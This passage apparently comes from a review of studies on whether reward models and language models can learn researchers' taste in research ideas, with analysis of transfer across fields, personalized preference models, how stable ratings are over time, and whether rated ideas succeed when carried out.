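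The weight scientists give to each criterion has varied between fields and over time. Kuhn notes that people once expected close numerical agreement with observation only in astronomy, then in mechanics from the seventeenth century, and later in chemistry. Usefulness has mattered more to chemists than to mathematicians or physicists. Kuhn thought some disagreement was healthy, because a new theory needs supporters who will develop it before the evidence is conclusive, and the old one needs defenders. He was writing about choosing between theories, but choosing between projects involves similar trade-offs.

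Kuhn's account implies that taste should transfer partly from one field to another. Suppose two fields judge ideas by accuracy and scope, and that these qualities vary independently and by the same amount. One field gives accuracy twice the weight of scope, and the other does the reverse. The correlation between their overall scores is

r = (2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (2² + 1²) = 0.8

If the scores are normally distributed, the two fields will agree on 1/2 + arcsin(0.8)/π, or about 80%, of random pairs. A model that learned the first field's taste perfectly would therefore be right about 80% of the time in the second. All its mistakes would be on pairs where one idea has more accuracy and the other more scope, because an idea that is better in both respects scores higher under either field's weights.

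### Why is psychology easier to predict than public administration?

Gong and colleagues' models predicted the tier of the journal that published the pitched research much better in some fields than in others. The table also shows how well GPT-4.1 did in each field after training only on management.

| Field | Best untrained model | GPT-4.1 trained on management | Best model trained on the field |
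|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 33.5% | 43.5% | 85.5% |
| Economics | 44.5% | 43.5% | 69.5% |
| Communication | 31.5% | 31.5% | 67.5% |
| Sociology | 31.9% | 35.0% | 65.5% |
| Management | 38.8% | 55.0% | 59.2% |
| Political science | 35.0% | 40.0% | 58.5% |
| Business and finance | 33.5% | 39.0% | 55.5% |
| Public administration | 30.0% | 33.0% | 55.0% |

Each field had 200 test pitches, so the 30-point gap between psychology and public administration is far too large to be chance. The amount of training data doesn't explain it either. Psychology had 2,476 training examples and public administration had 2,251. Business and finance had 4,550 but did hardly better than public administration.

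Gong and colleagues suggest that psychology has more standardised publishing conventions, such as structured abstracts and explicit hypotheses, which make the relationship between ideas and journals clearer. They acknowledge that they have no independent measure of this. Their explanation is also weakened because they used one language model to rewrite every paper as a one-paragraph pitch of 120 to 150 words, which would have removed most of the standard formatting.

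Psychologists might also agree more about which ideas are good, but nobody has tested this with these pitches. Gong and colleagues collected human ratings only in management, and they name psychology and public administration as the natural places to collect more.

The lists of journals suggest a simpler explanation, which is that a model could place many of the psychology pitches in the right tier from their subject or type alone. Much of psychology's third tier consists of journals about particular subjects, including happiness, ageing and the psychology of women. The bottom tier includes journals about religion and about pregnancy and infancy. The top two tiers contain three journals that mainly publish reviews, which are easy to tell apart from reports of experiments.

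In public administration, journals in the upper tiers cover similar topics. *Public Administration Review* is in the top tier, for example, and *Public Management Review* is in the second. The trained model did best on the bottom tier, identifying 72% of the pitches. That tier includes journals about climate policy, accounting, local government and Chinese governance.

The pattern of errors gives another way to test this. Suppose a model places every pitch on a single scale of quality, with errors of similar size in both directions. A pitch from the top or bottom tier can slip in only one direction, while a pitch from a middle tier can slip either up or down. If the tiers are evenly spaced and each possible slip has probability e, then

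accuracy at the ends = 1 − e

accuracy in the middle = 1 − 2e

overall accuracy = 1 − 1.5e

An overall accuracy of 85.5% makes e about 0.097. The psychology model should then have been right about 90% of the time on the top and bottom tiers and 81% on the middle two, but it was right 83% and 88% of the time, respectively. With 100 pitches in each group, chance and a slight preference for the middle labels could account for some of this difference, but a model that judged only quality would not be expected to produce this pattern.

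The economics model's results are even harder to explain by quality. It labelled 38 pitches as third-tier, and 37 of them were. A model that judged quality should often confuse this tier with the ones above and below, but the third tier includes specialist journals in economic history, health economics and population economics, which a model can recognise by subject. The model identified only 46% of the pitches from the five leading general journals, mostly because it assigned so many pitches to the second tier.

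Some of the tiers also reflect which topics researchers consider central to their field. Sociology's bottom tier contains *Annals of Tourism Research*, a leading journal in tourism studies. A model that learns to put tourism research at the bottom has learned what sociologists consider marginal to sociology, not which research is badly conceived. Gong and colleagues flagged this and several similar cases for separate checks.

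At least four journals appear in different tiers on two fields' lists. *Regulation & Governance* is in the second tier for public administration and the third for political science, so the same paper would get different labels depending on the list. This could reflect a real difference in taste, since political scientists may find such work less central to their concerns. It could also come from how the experts who made each list drew the boundaries.

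Subject matter and the choice of tiers therefore probably explain much of psychology's lead, though not necessarily all of it. A better comparison would use pitches on the same subject from different tiers, and have psychologists and public administration scholars rate them too. If the difference between the fields disappeared in that comparison, there would be little reason to attribute psychology's lead to consensus.

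### Does taste learned in one field work in another?

After training on management, GPT-4.1 averaged 37.9% accuracy in the seven other fields, compared with 25% for random guessing. That is not much better than the best untrained model in each field, which averaged 34.3%, and in economics the trained model did slightly worse. The three smaller models trained on management averaged between 32.4% and 33.3%.

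Gong and colleagues also report the smaller models' scores without training. Training on management raised each model's average in the other fields by about 6 to 7 points, while training on those fields directly raised it by 33 to 37 points. Management training therefore provided only 15% to 22% of the improvement that direct training did.

Transfer was not reliably better between closely related subjects. All three smaller models scored about 25% in public administration, no better than chance, even though the field has much in common with management. They scored 37% to 41% in political science.

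These figures could overstate or understate how much taste the fields share. Some of the untrained models scored exactly 25%, as a model that put every pitch in the same tier would, so part of the later gain may come from learning to use all four labels. But the management-trained models called too many pitches "strong" and too few "limited" in every other field, so some of their errors may come from misplaced boundaries between tiers, as with the untrained models in management. Comparing pairs would avoid this, but Gong and colleagues ran their pairwise test only in management.

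Tong and colleagues did test transfer with pairs, comparing versions of Scientific Judge trained on computer science alone with versions trained on all fields. The results below are for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which got credit only if it chose correctly with the pair shown in both orders.

| Field tested | Untrained | Trained on computer science | Trained on all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
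| Computer science | 73.4% | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Mathematics | 79.9% | 83.3% | 89.7% |
| Physics | 64.4% | 70.9% | 81.2% |
| Other fields | 63.9% | 71.2% | 77.4% |

Training only on computer science raised accuracy by 3.4 points in mathematics and 6.5 in physics, a bit more than a third of the 9.8 and 16.8 points gained by training on all fields. The gain in mathematics amounts to only about seven pairs out of roughly 200, so it could be due to chance. In the "other fields", training on computer science gave just over half of the improvement, but these fields include statistical machine learning and image processing, which are close to computer science.

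Computer science supplied only about a tenth of the training pairs, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But adding almost 645,000 pairs from other fields raised the accuracy in computer science by only 0.8 points. If the amount of data were the main reason for the gap in physics, the extra pairs should have helped more in computer science. More likely, the physics pairs contained something specific to physics.

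Larger models complicate this conclusion. Qwen2.5-32B reached 79.1% in physics after training only on computer science and 79.4% after training on all fields. Its overall scores were 81.8% and 81.5%, respectively, so adding physics and mathematics pairs made no measurable improvement. Qwen2.5-14B showed almost the same pattern. These models may already have contained information about which kinds of physics papers attract citations, and needed training only to use it when choosing between two papers. The Qwen3 model is similar in total size to Qwen2.5-32B but uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, which may be why it benefited from more examples.

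Tong and colleagues also used 160 pairs of biology preprints to test judges trained on all their fields. Training raised the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 65.0% to 70.6%, a gain of nine pairs. They describe biology as absent from the training data, but their "other fields" include quantitative biology. So the test shows that the judge can assess a different kind of biology paper, from another preprint server, and that training helps modestly.

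### What partial transfer shows

One way to describe these results is to divide what a model learns from a field into two parts:

score in field k = shared part + part specific to field k

Only the part of taste that fields share should help in another field. The part specific to one field may do nothing in another, or do harm if the other field prefers the opposite. For instance, someone trained on the social scientists' remarks about originality might look for a new method in a history proposal and overlook a new approach.

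The shared part of taste could be quality in a broad sense. An idea that solves an important problem in a way others can build on is likely to do well in many fields. But clear writing, confident claims and a useful-sounding title may also help a paper in many fields. A model that learned only to recognise good abstracts would therefore transfer from computer science to physics as well.

Some of the shared part may not concern research, since learning to ignore the order of the papers would improve the judge's score in every field. Reporting how often each model's choice changed when the order was swapped, before and after training, would show how much of the transfer comes from this. Somebody could also test whether the transfer depends on presentation by rewriting all the abstracts in one plain style. Gong and colleagues' pitches have a uniform style, and their small models showed little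 transfer, but the tests differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

The part of taste specific to a field is just as ambiguous. It may include the field's values, such as the chemists' greater interest in usefulness, but also facts, such as which instruments physicists are about to start using, and conventions about which journals count as central. A larger reward model can learn more facts, and people can revise a list of journals. But if two fields weigh the same qualities differently, more knowledge won't produce one ranking that suits both.

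### Differences within a discipline

There is much less evidence about subfields. In Inglis and Aberdein's study, mathematicians' research area did not predict how they rated the proof, but the study used only one proof. The overall rate of disagreement between the two NeurIPS committees can't show whether two theorists agree more often than a theorist and an experimenter do, because it combines papers on subjects from learning theory to neuroscience.

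The ten researchers who rated proposals for TASTE also worked across different areas. The project's initial human-written proposals covered AI control (work on keeping untrusted models from doing harm), models deliberately misaligned for study, and methods for supervising very capable models. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that raters sometimes judged work outside their expertise, and relied on the confidence filter to reduce the effect. The filter works only if raters recognize when they lack expertise. The published agreement rates combine judgments from all these areas.

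Baig and colleagues recommend organising future ratings around researchers' narrower areas of expertise, because much of the disagreement came from different expectations about facts. The recommendation is reasonable, but it may not increase agreement. In the Norwegian grant data, specialists disagreed more than general panel members. Lamont and Guetzkow report less deference on panels from a single discipline, where people's expertise overlaps and no one can easily win an argument by claiming authority.

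One could test this directly by giving the same proposals to several specialists and several researchers from neighbouring areas. If the specialists agreed with one another but the outsiders agreed neither with them nor among themselves, the outsiders would probably be missing relevant knowledge. If each group agreed internally but disagreed with the other, the subfields would have different standards or different shared beliefs. Distinguishing a 60% agreement rate from a 70% one would take about 350 independent comparisons in each group. TASTE had 370 comparisons in total before filtering, and many shared proposals and raters.

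## Can a reward model learn one researcher's taste?

A reward model trained on the pooled judgements of specialists in the same subfield gives one answer for all of them, even when they disagree. In late 2026, two groups instead trained a separate model for each researcher. One group used 25 comparisons from each of seven people, and the other used 2,000 ratings from each of two. Their models predict individual choices fairly well, but most of the accuracy seems to come from preferences that the raters share.

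### Shared scores, personal weights

*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the description of a proposal from a researcher's preference for it. A language model scores every proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. Parsimony is high when a proposal needs only a few parts. Algorithmic complexity is high when the proposal makes a well-supported claim to save computing resources. The scores are the same for every researcher, and researchers differ only in how they turn them into a choice.

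To compare proposals A and B, Fan and colleagues subtract B's six scores from A's, which gives the differences x_1 to x_6. The predicted preference is

U = w_1 × x_1 + … + w_6 × x_6 + sum over rules r of α_r × (a_r(A) − a_r(B))

The model predicts the researcher will choose A if U is positive and B if it is negative. Each w is the weight of one criterion. Each rule r describes a kind of proposal. The term a_r(A) is 1 if A is of that kind and 0 if it isn't, and α_r is how much the researcher likes or dislikes that kind. As in the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(−U)).

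Suppose two researchers compare the risky theory with the safe survey, with these invented scores and weights:

| Criterion | Theory | Survey | Difference | First researcher's weight | Second researcher's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Novelty | 3 | 1 | +2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Importance | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Parsimony | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Depth | 3 | 1 | +2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
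| Algorithmic complexity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For the first researcher, U is −0.4 + 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.8, which gives the theory a 69% chance. For the second, U is −0.4 + 0.4 − 1.2 + 0.6 = −0.6, which gives it a 35% chance. Both agree that the theory is more novel and more complicated, but they choose different proposals.

Rules cover preferences that depend on a combination of qualities. Perhaps the first researcher likes novelty but distrusts new ideas that need complicated methods. A rule with a strength of −1.0 for proposals with a novelty of 3 and a parsimony of 1 or less would lower U from 0.8 to −0.2 and change the prediction to the survey. Reducing the weight on novelty would also predict this pair correctly, but it would undervalue new ideas with simple methods.

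The six criteria leave out feasibility, which is probably the best reason to choose the survey. If rules based on the six scores fail to explain a researcher's choices, the system can look for other properties in the text of the proposals. It could discover feasibility that way, but only if the pattern appears in several of the researcher's choices.

### Where the weights come from

Fan and colleagues took papers on quantum algorithms from SciRate, a site where readers can endorse preprints. A language model rewrote each paper as a proposal, turning its results into hypotheses. The researchers then produced two sets of scores. The reference scores use hindsight, including the finished paper, later discussion and citations. The working scores use only the proposal and the literature available when it could have been written.

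When the working model's scores are wrong, a "teacher" model uses the hindsight evidence to identify the cause and revises the scoring instructions, without mentioning anything that happened later. For example, the working model kept giving top marks for novelty to new arrangements of known mechanisms, so the revised instructions reserve a 3 for contributions such as a new basic building block or a new way of encoding a problem. Fan and colleagues keep a revision only if it makes scores more accurate for proposals that didn't prompt it. With GPT-5.5, these revisions reduced the average error from 0.216 to 0.183 points per criterion.

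The next step is to learn a population weighting, which is everyone's starting point. The name is a little misleading because the labels came from three language models, not from a population of physicists. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash each used hindsight evidence to pick the better research direction from a pair of proposals, and the majority choice became the label. The weighting and a set of general rules then had to predict these labels without hindsight.

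The hindsight evidence seems to help. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, accuracy at predicting the panel rose from 53.3% when the teacher had no hindsight to 66.7% when it did. But the test probably had only about 30 pairs, because every accuracy Fan and colleagues report for it is a multiple of one-thirtieth. The improvement would then be about four pairs.

Finally, seven quantum-algorithm researchers each compared 25 pairs of proposals in one sitting. Fan and colleagues used the first 15 comparisons to adjust the population weights and kept the other 10 for testing. If the adjusted weights still made recurring errors, a language model suggested personal rules. A rule was accepted only if it applied in at least five of the 15 comparisons and, when the system predicted each comparison from the other 14, corrected at least one error without causing any.

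### How much of the accuracy is personal?

The full method scored 69.3% on the researchers' test comparisons. This score gives more weight to confident choices, so one made with 90% confidence counts four times as much as one made with 60%. The best competing method, which fine-tuned a small language model, scored 64.2%. GPT-5.5 scored 47.9% when given the 15 comparisons in its prompt.

That last comparison favors the formula. As in Tong and colleagues' main test, a prediction counts only if it is right in both orders, so a language model that guessed would score 25%. Swapping A and B only reverses the sign of U, so the formula makes the same choice in both orders and would score about 50% with random weights. The 47.9% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 did worse than guessing, and some of the formula's lead probably comes from its consistency.

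A more useful baseline is the same system before it learned anything about the individual. The population weights alone scored 68.0%. Adjusting them for each researcher gave 67.9%, and adding personal rules raised the score to 69.3%. With only 70 test comparisons, the gain from personalization is about one comparison. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the starting point was already strong and that reweighting alone didn't help these researchers on average.

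Personalization looked more useful in a version built on GPT-5.4-mini, where accuracy rose from 53.8% with no personal comparisons to 61.3% with 15. But the overall trend is hard to trust, because adding just the 14th comparison lowered accuracy from 64.8% to 59.9%.

The starting model had a larger effect. Fan and colleagues replaced the population weighting with other judges and repeated the same personal adjustment. The final score was 64.4% when they started from a small version of Tong and colleagues' Scientific Judge, which was trained on citations, and 58.3% when they started from a general-purpose judge. Fifteen comparisons were too few to override what the starting model favored. A model presented as one researcher's taste might therefore mostly reflect someone else's.

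Still, some researchers differ in ways the average doesn't show. Two researchers, labelled U04 and U05, judged the same ten test pairs and made opposite choices on five. In one pair, U04 preferred a proposal on optimal quantum simulation, while U05 preferred one on a Fourier-based method. The population weighting makes the same prediction for both researchers, so it can't be right about both when they disagree. After personalization, the system predicted both researchers' choices correctly on three of the five pairs. Across all ten pairs, correct predictions rose from four to eight for U04 but fell from seven to six for U05. Fan and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it shows that a few comparisons can reveal opposite preferences, not that they usually do.

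It is also unclear whether U04 and U05 differed in their weights. They recorded a choice and a confidence level, but nobody asked whether they accepted the six scores. One of them may have thought a proposal was less novel than its score indicated. When Baig and colleagues recorded AI safety researchers' discussions, misreadings and different expectations about facts together caused more disagreements than different priorities did. Fan and colleagues' formula has to treat all of these causes as personal preferences. If U05 chose a proposal because of a misreading, the fitted weights would reflect that mistake.

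Fan and colleagues also tested the system with 20 researchers in quantum research, computer science, statistics and medicine. They compared it with GPT-5.5, which received the same history of each person's choices. When the two systems recommended different proposals, the researcher saw both side by side without knowing which system had picked which. A proposal scored 0 points if the researcher ignored it, 1 if they inspected it, 2 if they edited it and 3 if they adopted it. The personalized system won 68.4% of the pairs that weren't tied, and its average lead across all pairs, including ties, was 0.125 points.

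This is encouraging for a tool that suggests ideas, but no user produced more than 12 such comparisons. The study also didn't test the system against its own population weighting alone, so the shared scores could explain the win just as well as the personal adjustments. And adopting a proposal on a website is a much smaller commitment than spending a year on it.

### Training on thousands of ratings

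In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected far more data from fewer people. They started with 400 requests for research ideas that people had submitted to the platform Hypogenic AI. Five language models each wrote one idea per request, for a total of 2,000. Two PhD researchers rated every idea from −2 to 2 according to how much they liked it. Three language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) scored the same ideas on qualities such as novelty, feasibility and excitement, and Gu and colleagues added up each model's scores.

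They then trained a separate reward model on each rater's judgements, starting from the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model each time. The training target for idea j is its share of

target_j = exp(y_j / 0.5) / sum over the request's ideas k of exp(y_k / 0.5)

where y is the rating. If a PhD researcher rates five ideas 2, 1, 0, 0 and −1, the first gets 85% of the target and the second 12%. Training therefore concentrates on finding the rater's favorite, although a smaller term in the loss also rewards predicting the ratings themselves. Gu and colleagues later used the reward models to train policies that write ideas.

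The table shows how often each reward model ranked two ideas for the same request in the same order as a given rater. It covers 80 requests that the models had not trained on and leaves out pairs that the rater scored equally or, for language-model raters, almost equally.

| Rater to predict | Trained on Terra | Trained on Gemini | Trained on Haiku | Trained on PhD 1 | Trained on PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
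| Terra | 77.4% | 76.0% | 76.8% | 67.3% | 59.9% |
| Gemini | 83.6% | 91.9% | 91.3% | 71.1% | 60.3% |
| Haiku | 82.7% | 90.7% | 91.7% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| PhD 1 | 67.1% | 60.5% | 54.4% | 76.6% | 74.7% |
| PhD 2 | 62.0% | 53.0% | 45.8% | 74.6% | 80.0% |

Every rater's own model predicted that rater best. For PhD 2, their own model was right on 80.0% of pairs, compared with 74.6% for the model trained on PhD 1. For PhD 1, their own model was right on 76.6%, compared with 74.7% for the model trained on PhD 2. So a model trained on either person learned most of what it needed to predict the other.

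The remaining advantage may be smaller than it looks, because Gu and colleagues used the same 80 requests to choose which saved version of each model to keep. They kept the version that best predicted the model's own rater, which favors the matched model. This or chance could easily explain the 1.9-point gap for PhD 1, but the 5.3-point gap for PhD 2 is more likely to include a real difference.

Another worry is that the reward models may have learned to recognize which language model wrote an idea. The five writers ranged from an 8-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.6 Sol, and they probably had recognizable styles. If PhD 2 usually liked one writer's ideas best, a reward model could score well by identifying that writer without judging the research. Gu and colleagues hid the writers' names from the raters, which prevents bias from reputation but doesn't hide the writers' styles. A simple check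 would be to measure how accurately a fixed ranking of the five writers predicts each person's choices.

### Can language models stand in for human raters?

Language models can rate 2,000 ideas quickly, while a person who spent one minute on each would need more than 33 hours. But the model trained on Haiku's ratings predicted PhD 2's preferences on only 45.8% of pairs, slightly worse than a coin flip, so Haiku was not a useful substitute for PhD 2. Terra was a better substitute, at 62.0% for PhD 2 and 67.1% for PhD 1, but in both cases the other human was much better than Terra.

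Agreement among language models also doesn't show that their ratings capture a researcher's taste. The model trained on Haiku's ratings predicted Gemini's preferences on more than 90% of pairs, and vice versa. A developer who checked Haiku's ratings against Gemini's would have concluded that they were reliable, but neither set of ratings predicted PhD 2's preferences well.

The 45.8% reflects more than the disagreement between Haiku and PhD 2. In the reverse test, the model trained on PhD 2's ratings predicted Haiku's preferences on 60.0% of pairs. If both figures measured only how similar the two raters were, they should be closer. The tests used different sets of pairs, because each left out ties in the ratings being predicted. The reward models trained on language models' ratings also received a literature review with each idea, while those trained on people's ratings did not. Comparing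 Haiku's and PhD 2's own ratings of the 2,000 ideas would avoid both problems.

How Gu and colleagues combined Haiku's scores could matter too. Haiku gave each idea seven scores, two of them for novelty, and all seven counted equally. If PhD 2 cares mostly about feasibility, the individual scores could be informative even though their total isn't. Following Fan and colleagues, one could fit PhD 2's ratings with a separate weight for each score. Their population weighting came entirely from language models' judgements, yet it predicted seven physicists fairly well, so language models may be more useful for describing proposals than for deciding which one a particular person should prefer.

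Two people form only one pair, which is too few to show how much researchers' tastes vary in general. PhD 1 and PhD 2 may be unusually alike or unusually different, so the table could understate or overstate how personal taste is. The study also can't separate individual taste from the effects of training, seniority or field. The requests ranged from mathematics to public policy, so both researchers must have judged many ideas far from their own work.

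### Would the same person choose the same way again?

A personal reward model is worth training only if the person's preferences last. Neither group reports asking anyone to judge the same ideas again later. Fan and colleagues' test is especially weak here because the 15 training and 10 test comparisons came from one sitting, and some proposals appeared in both sets. A passing mood, or a temporary interest in one of those proposals, would make the predictions look more accurate.

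*An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (Schmaling and Gallo, 2024) provides some of the only direct evidence on whether reviewers of research proposals agree with themselves. Schmaling and Gallo found no earlier reports on this for grant reviewers. They had 83 experienced reviewers score short summaries of two proposals, one outstanding and one with weaknesses, and score them again two weeks later. The second time, they replaced the numbers on the scale with words to make the first scores harder to remember.

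The intraclass correlation between the two rounds was 0.61 for the overall score of the outstanding proposal. Among the weaker proposals, it was 0.53 for the one with doubts about the investigator, 0.62 for the one with doubts about both the investigator and the approach, and 0.00 for the one with doubts about only the approach. That last proposal is the most like the risky theory, and reviewers' first scores for it did not predict their second ones. But only 26 people scored it, so the true correlation could be nearly 0.4.

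Another limitation is that Schmaling and Gallo calculated each correlation for a single proposal, so the correlations measure whether the reviewers who were harshest in the first round were harshest again in the second. This differs slightly from stable taste, because a reviewer who always marks generously would count as consistent. Measuring the stability of taste would require asking each reviewer to rank many similar proposals twice.

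The best evidence on repeated pairwise choices comes from medicine. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked online participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, participants almost never changed their answers. On controversial pairs, they went against their own usual choice about 10% to 18% of the time.

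If research choices are similarly inconsistent, that limits how accurate a personal reward model can be. If someone makes their usual choice 86% of the time, even a model that always predicted their usual choice would be wrong 14% of the time. A personal model can improve on a shared one only for pairs on which people disagree, and Boerstler and colleagues' participants were least consistent on those pairs. When the researchers fitted a separate model to each session, models of the same person made significantly different predictions.

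People's choices may still be more consistent than their explanations. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment does in the story, then repeat the task months later. The expert divided the texts in mostly the same places but labelled the segments differently. One reader of ancient myths is very weak evidence about scientists, but the result fits the finding that mathematicians agree more about which equations are beautiful than about why.

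Tastes also change over the years, often for good reasons. A researcher who learns a new technique or watches a favorite approach fail should start choosing differently. A model trained on their old ratings would keep recommending what they used to like. Gu and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work.

### Learning a researcher's blind spots

A model that predicts a researcher's choices perfectly will also reproduce their mistakes. This does limited harm if the researcher sees every idea and uses the model as a second opinion. The harm is greater when the model decides which ideas the researcher sees. In the worked example, the second researcher would choose the theory 35% of the time, but a system that showed only the proposal it ranked higher would always show the survey. The researcher could never choose the theory, so the system would never receive the choice that could correct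 its weights.

Fan and colleagues' live system has a loop of this kind, since each person's responses shape the pool of proposals in the next round. Their rules offer some protection against the crudest kind of narrowing, because a personal property must describe a preference that could apply across topics. The system can't simply learn that someone likes Fourier-based methods, but the rules would still allow a general prejudice, such as a distrust of complicated proofs.

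*Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) describes a system for generating ideas at some distance from a researcher's past preferences. The system profiles the researcher from their earlier work, including their skills and the problems they left open. It then prompts for directions that the researcher could carry out, could assess critically, and would have to stretch to pursue, which rules out those that merely repeat earlier work.

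This could help a researcher move into neighboring areas, but it may not fix a blind spot. The profile is based on the researcher's past work, and the first two conditions rule out ideas too far from it. Someone who has avoided theory for twenty years might never get a theoretical suggestion. A more direct safeguard would be to show every researcher a few ideas that their own model ranks low, preferably ones that colleagues' models rank high, and record which they choose. These choices would also provide the data needed to test whether the model had learned a lasting preference or a passing mood.

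## Does good taste predict good results, and could results serve as the reward instead?

A model could learn a researcher's lasting preferences perfectly and still recommend projects that fail. Human judgements make a good reward only if the research that people prefer also tends to turn out well. To test that, somebody has to judge ideas and then carry them out. This is expensive, so few such tests exist. Most of them suggest that experts are poor at predicting which of several reasonable ideas will work.

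### Ideas before and after someone tries them

The most direct test comes from Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had rated ideas for research on language models and preferred those from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to those from researchers. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and gave each a random idea to carry out on a topic they knew. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the core method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and each wrote a short paper about it. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

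The table shows the average scores out of 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas fell by between one and two points on every measure, while the human ideas fell only on the overall score. The AI's scores dropped by significantly more than the human scores on every measure. The final scores don't establish that the AI's ideas were worse, because with only 43 projects the remaining gap could be due to chance.

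Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting that would be. Afterwards they could see that it hadn't helped much, took a lot of resources to run or hadn't been compared with a strong alternative. Some AI proposals also included plans that nobody could carry out. One scored high on excitement partly because native speakers of several languages would rate the results, but the researcher who carried it out had to use a language model as the judge. Researchers dropped a human evaluation from six AI ideas in this way, though excluding those ideas doesn't change the conclusion.

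The researchers spent less time on the AI's ideas, 94 hours compared with 113. That probably doesn't explain the drop, since reviewers thought both groups followed their ideas about equally closely and wrote equally good code.

On most measures, an idea's score before the experiments correlated only weakly with its score afterwards, and for the AI's ideas the two excitement scores had a moderate negative correlation. Some of this is noise, because the final scores are also reviewers' opinions. But a reward model trained on the first set of scores would have learned to favor the AI's ideas, whose advantage disappeared after the experiments.

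*HindSight* (2026) compares a language model's ratings of 200 ideas with papers published later. Ideas the model rated more novel were less likely to match a later paper, with a rank correlation of −0.29. This is weaker evidence of bad judgement, because a truly novel idea should be less likely to match what others publish. Zhong and colleagues had the same trouble telling a weak idea from an unpopular one.

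### Predicting which experiment will work

Benchmark results leave less room for opinion than reviews do. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas that conference papers had tested on the same benchmarks, such as two ways of getting past a model's safeguards. They counted the idea that won on more benchmarks as the better one. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding and summarising earlier papers. The system picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

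Wen and colleagues also asked 25 language-processing researchers to predict the results for 45 of the pairs. Five specialists judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). A gap of seven pairs could be chance, but the experts' result is discouraging in itself. Individual specialists agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, but each specialist's own vote counted toward that majority. Five people flipping coins would agree with their own majority 68.8% of the time. Individually, these experts may have been no better than chance, in which case taking a majority wouldn't help.

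Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models' accuracy of about 50% as random guessing, but guessing would score only 25% because, like Tong and colleagues, they required the right answer in both orders. Here too, training may partly have taught the model to give consistent answers across the two orders.

The system could also have learned the shortcut of picking the newer idea, since a paper's new method usually beats the older ones it is compared with, but the system's accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest other possible shortcuts, such as favoring more specialised ideas, and tested 289 of them. The system averaged 81.3% accuracy on pairs where a shortcut pointed to the right answer and 68.5% where it pointed to the wrong one, so it seems to have used some of these features without depending on them.

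The hardest test used 33 comparisons between unpublished ideas and their baselines, with results from researchers who had spent about 100 hours on each idea. The system got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the system can judge new ideas.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* fine-tunes small models on labels from public leaderboards. These models match or beat frontier models, and the paper proposes using them as reward models. Its experiments don't yet show how much the small models would help someone choose among new ideas.

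More recent models can make useful predictions without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose 288 changes to solutions for eight machine-learning competitions. Five models then predicted each new score from the code and a description of the change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would improve or worsen for 82% of the changes. The correlation between its predicted score changes and the actual score changes was 0.7. All five models underestimated large effects.

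A correlation of 0.7 could save a lot of computing time. If the predicted and real gains are normally distributed and have a correlation of r, then on average

gain from the idea ranked first = r × gain from the best idea

where both gains are measured from the average idea. The best of 100 ideas is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average. With r at 0.7, a single experiment on the top-ranked idea gains about 1.75 standard deviations. Without predictions, somebody would have to test about 16 random ideas and keep the best one to do as well. The weakest of the five models had a correlation of 0.36, which is worth only about three experiments.

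Those savings would probably be smaller in real research. Half the time, Bansal and colleagues asked for ideas that would worsen the score, so that the outcomes would vary in both directions. Telling those ideas apart from attempted improvements is presumably easier than ranking several serious attempts.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested predictions on 1,173 experiments in which people or models were trying to score well. The simplest forecast, used as the baseline, was that each experiment would score the same as the previous one. The best models' predictions closed about half the gap between this baseline and the limit that random variation between runs puts on accuracy.

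### Do better grant scores lead to better research?

Grant review scores can be compared with results that take years, rather than hours, to appear. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of about 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Among funded grants, those with a review score one standard deviation worse went on to collect 15% fewer citations. They also led to 19% fewer publications with a high impact, and the number of patents that built on them was 14% lower. The pattern held among applicants with similar publication records, so reviewers seemed to see something in the proposals besides the applicants' past success.

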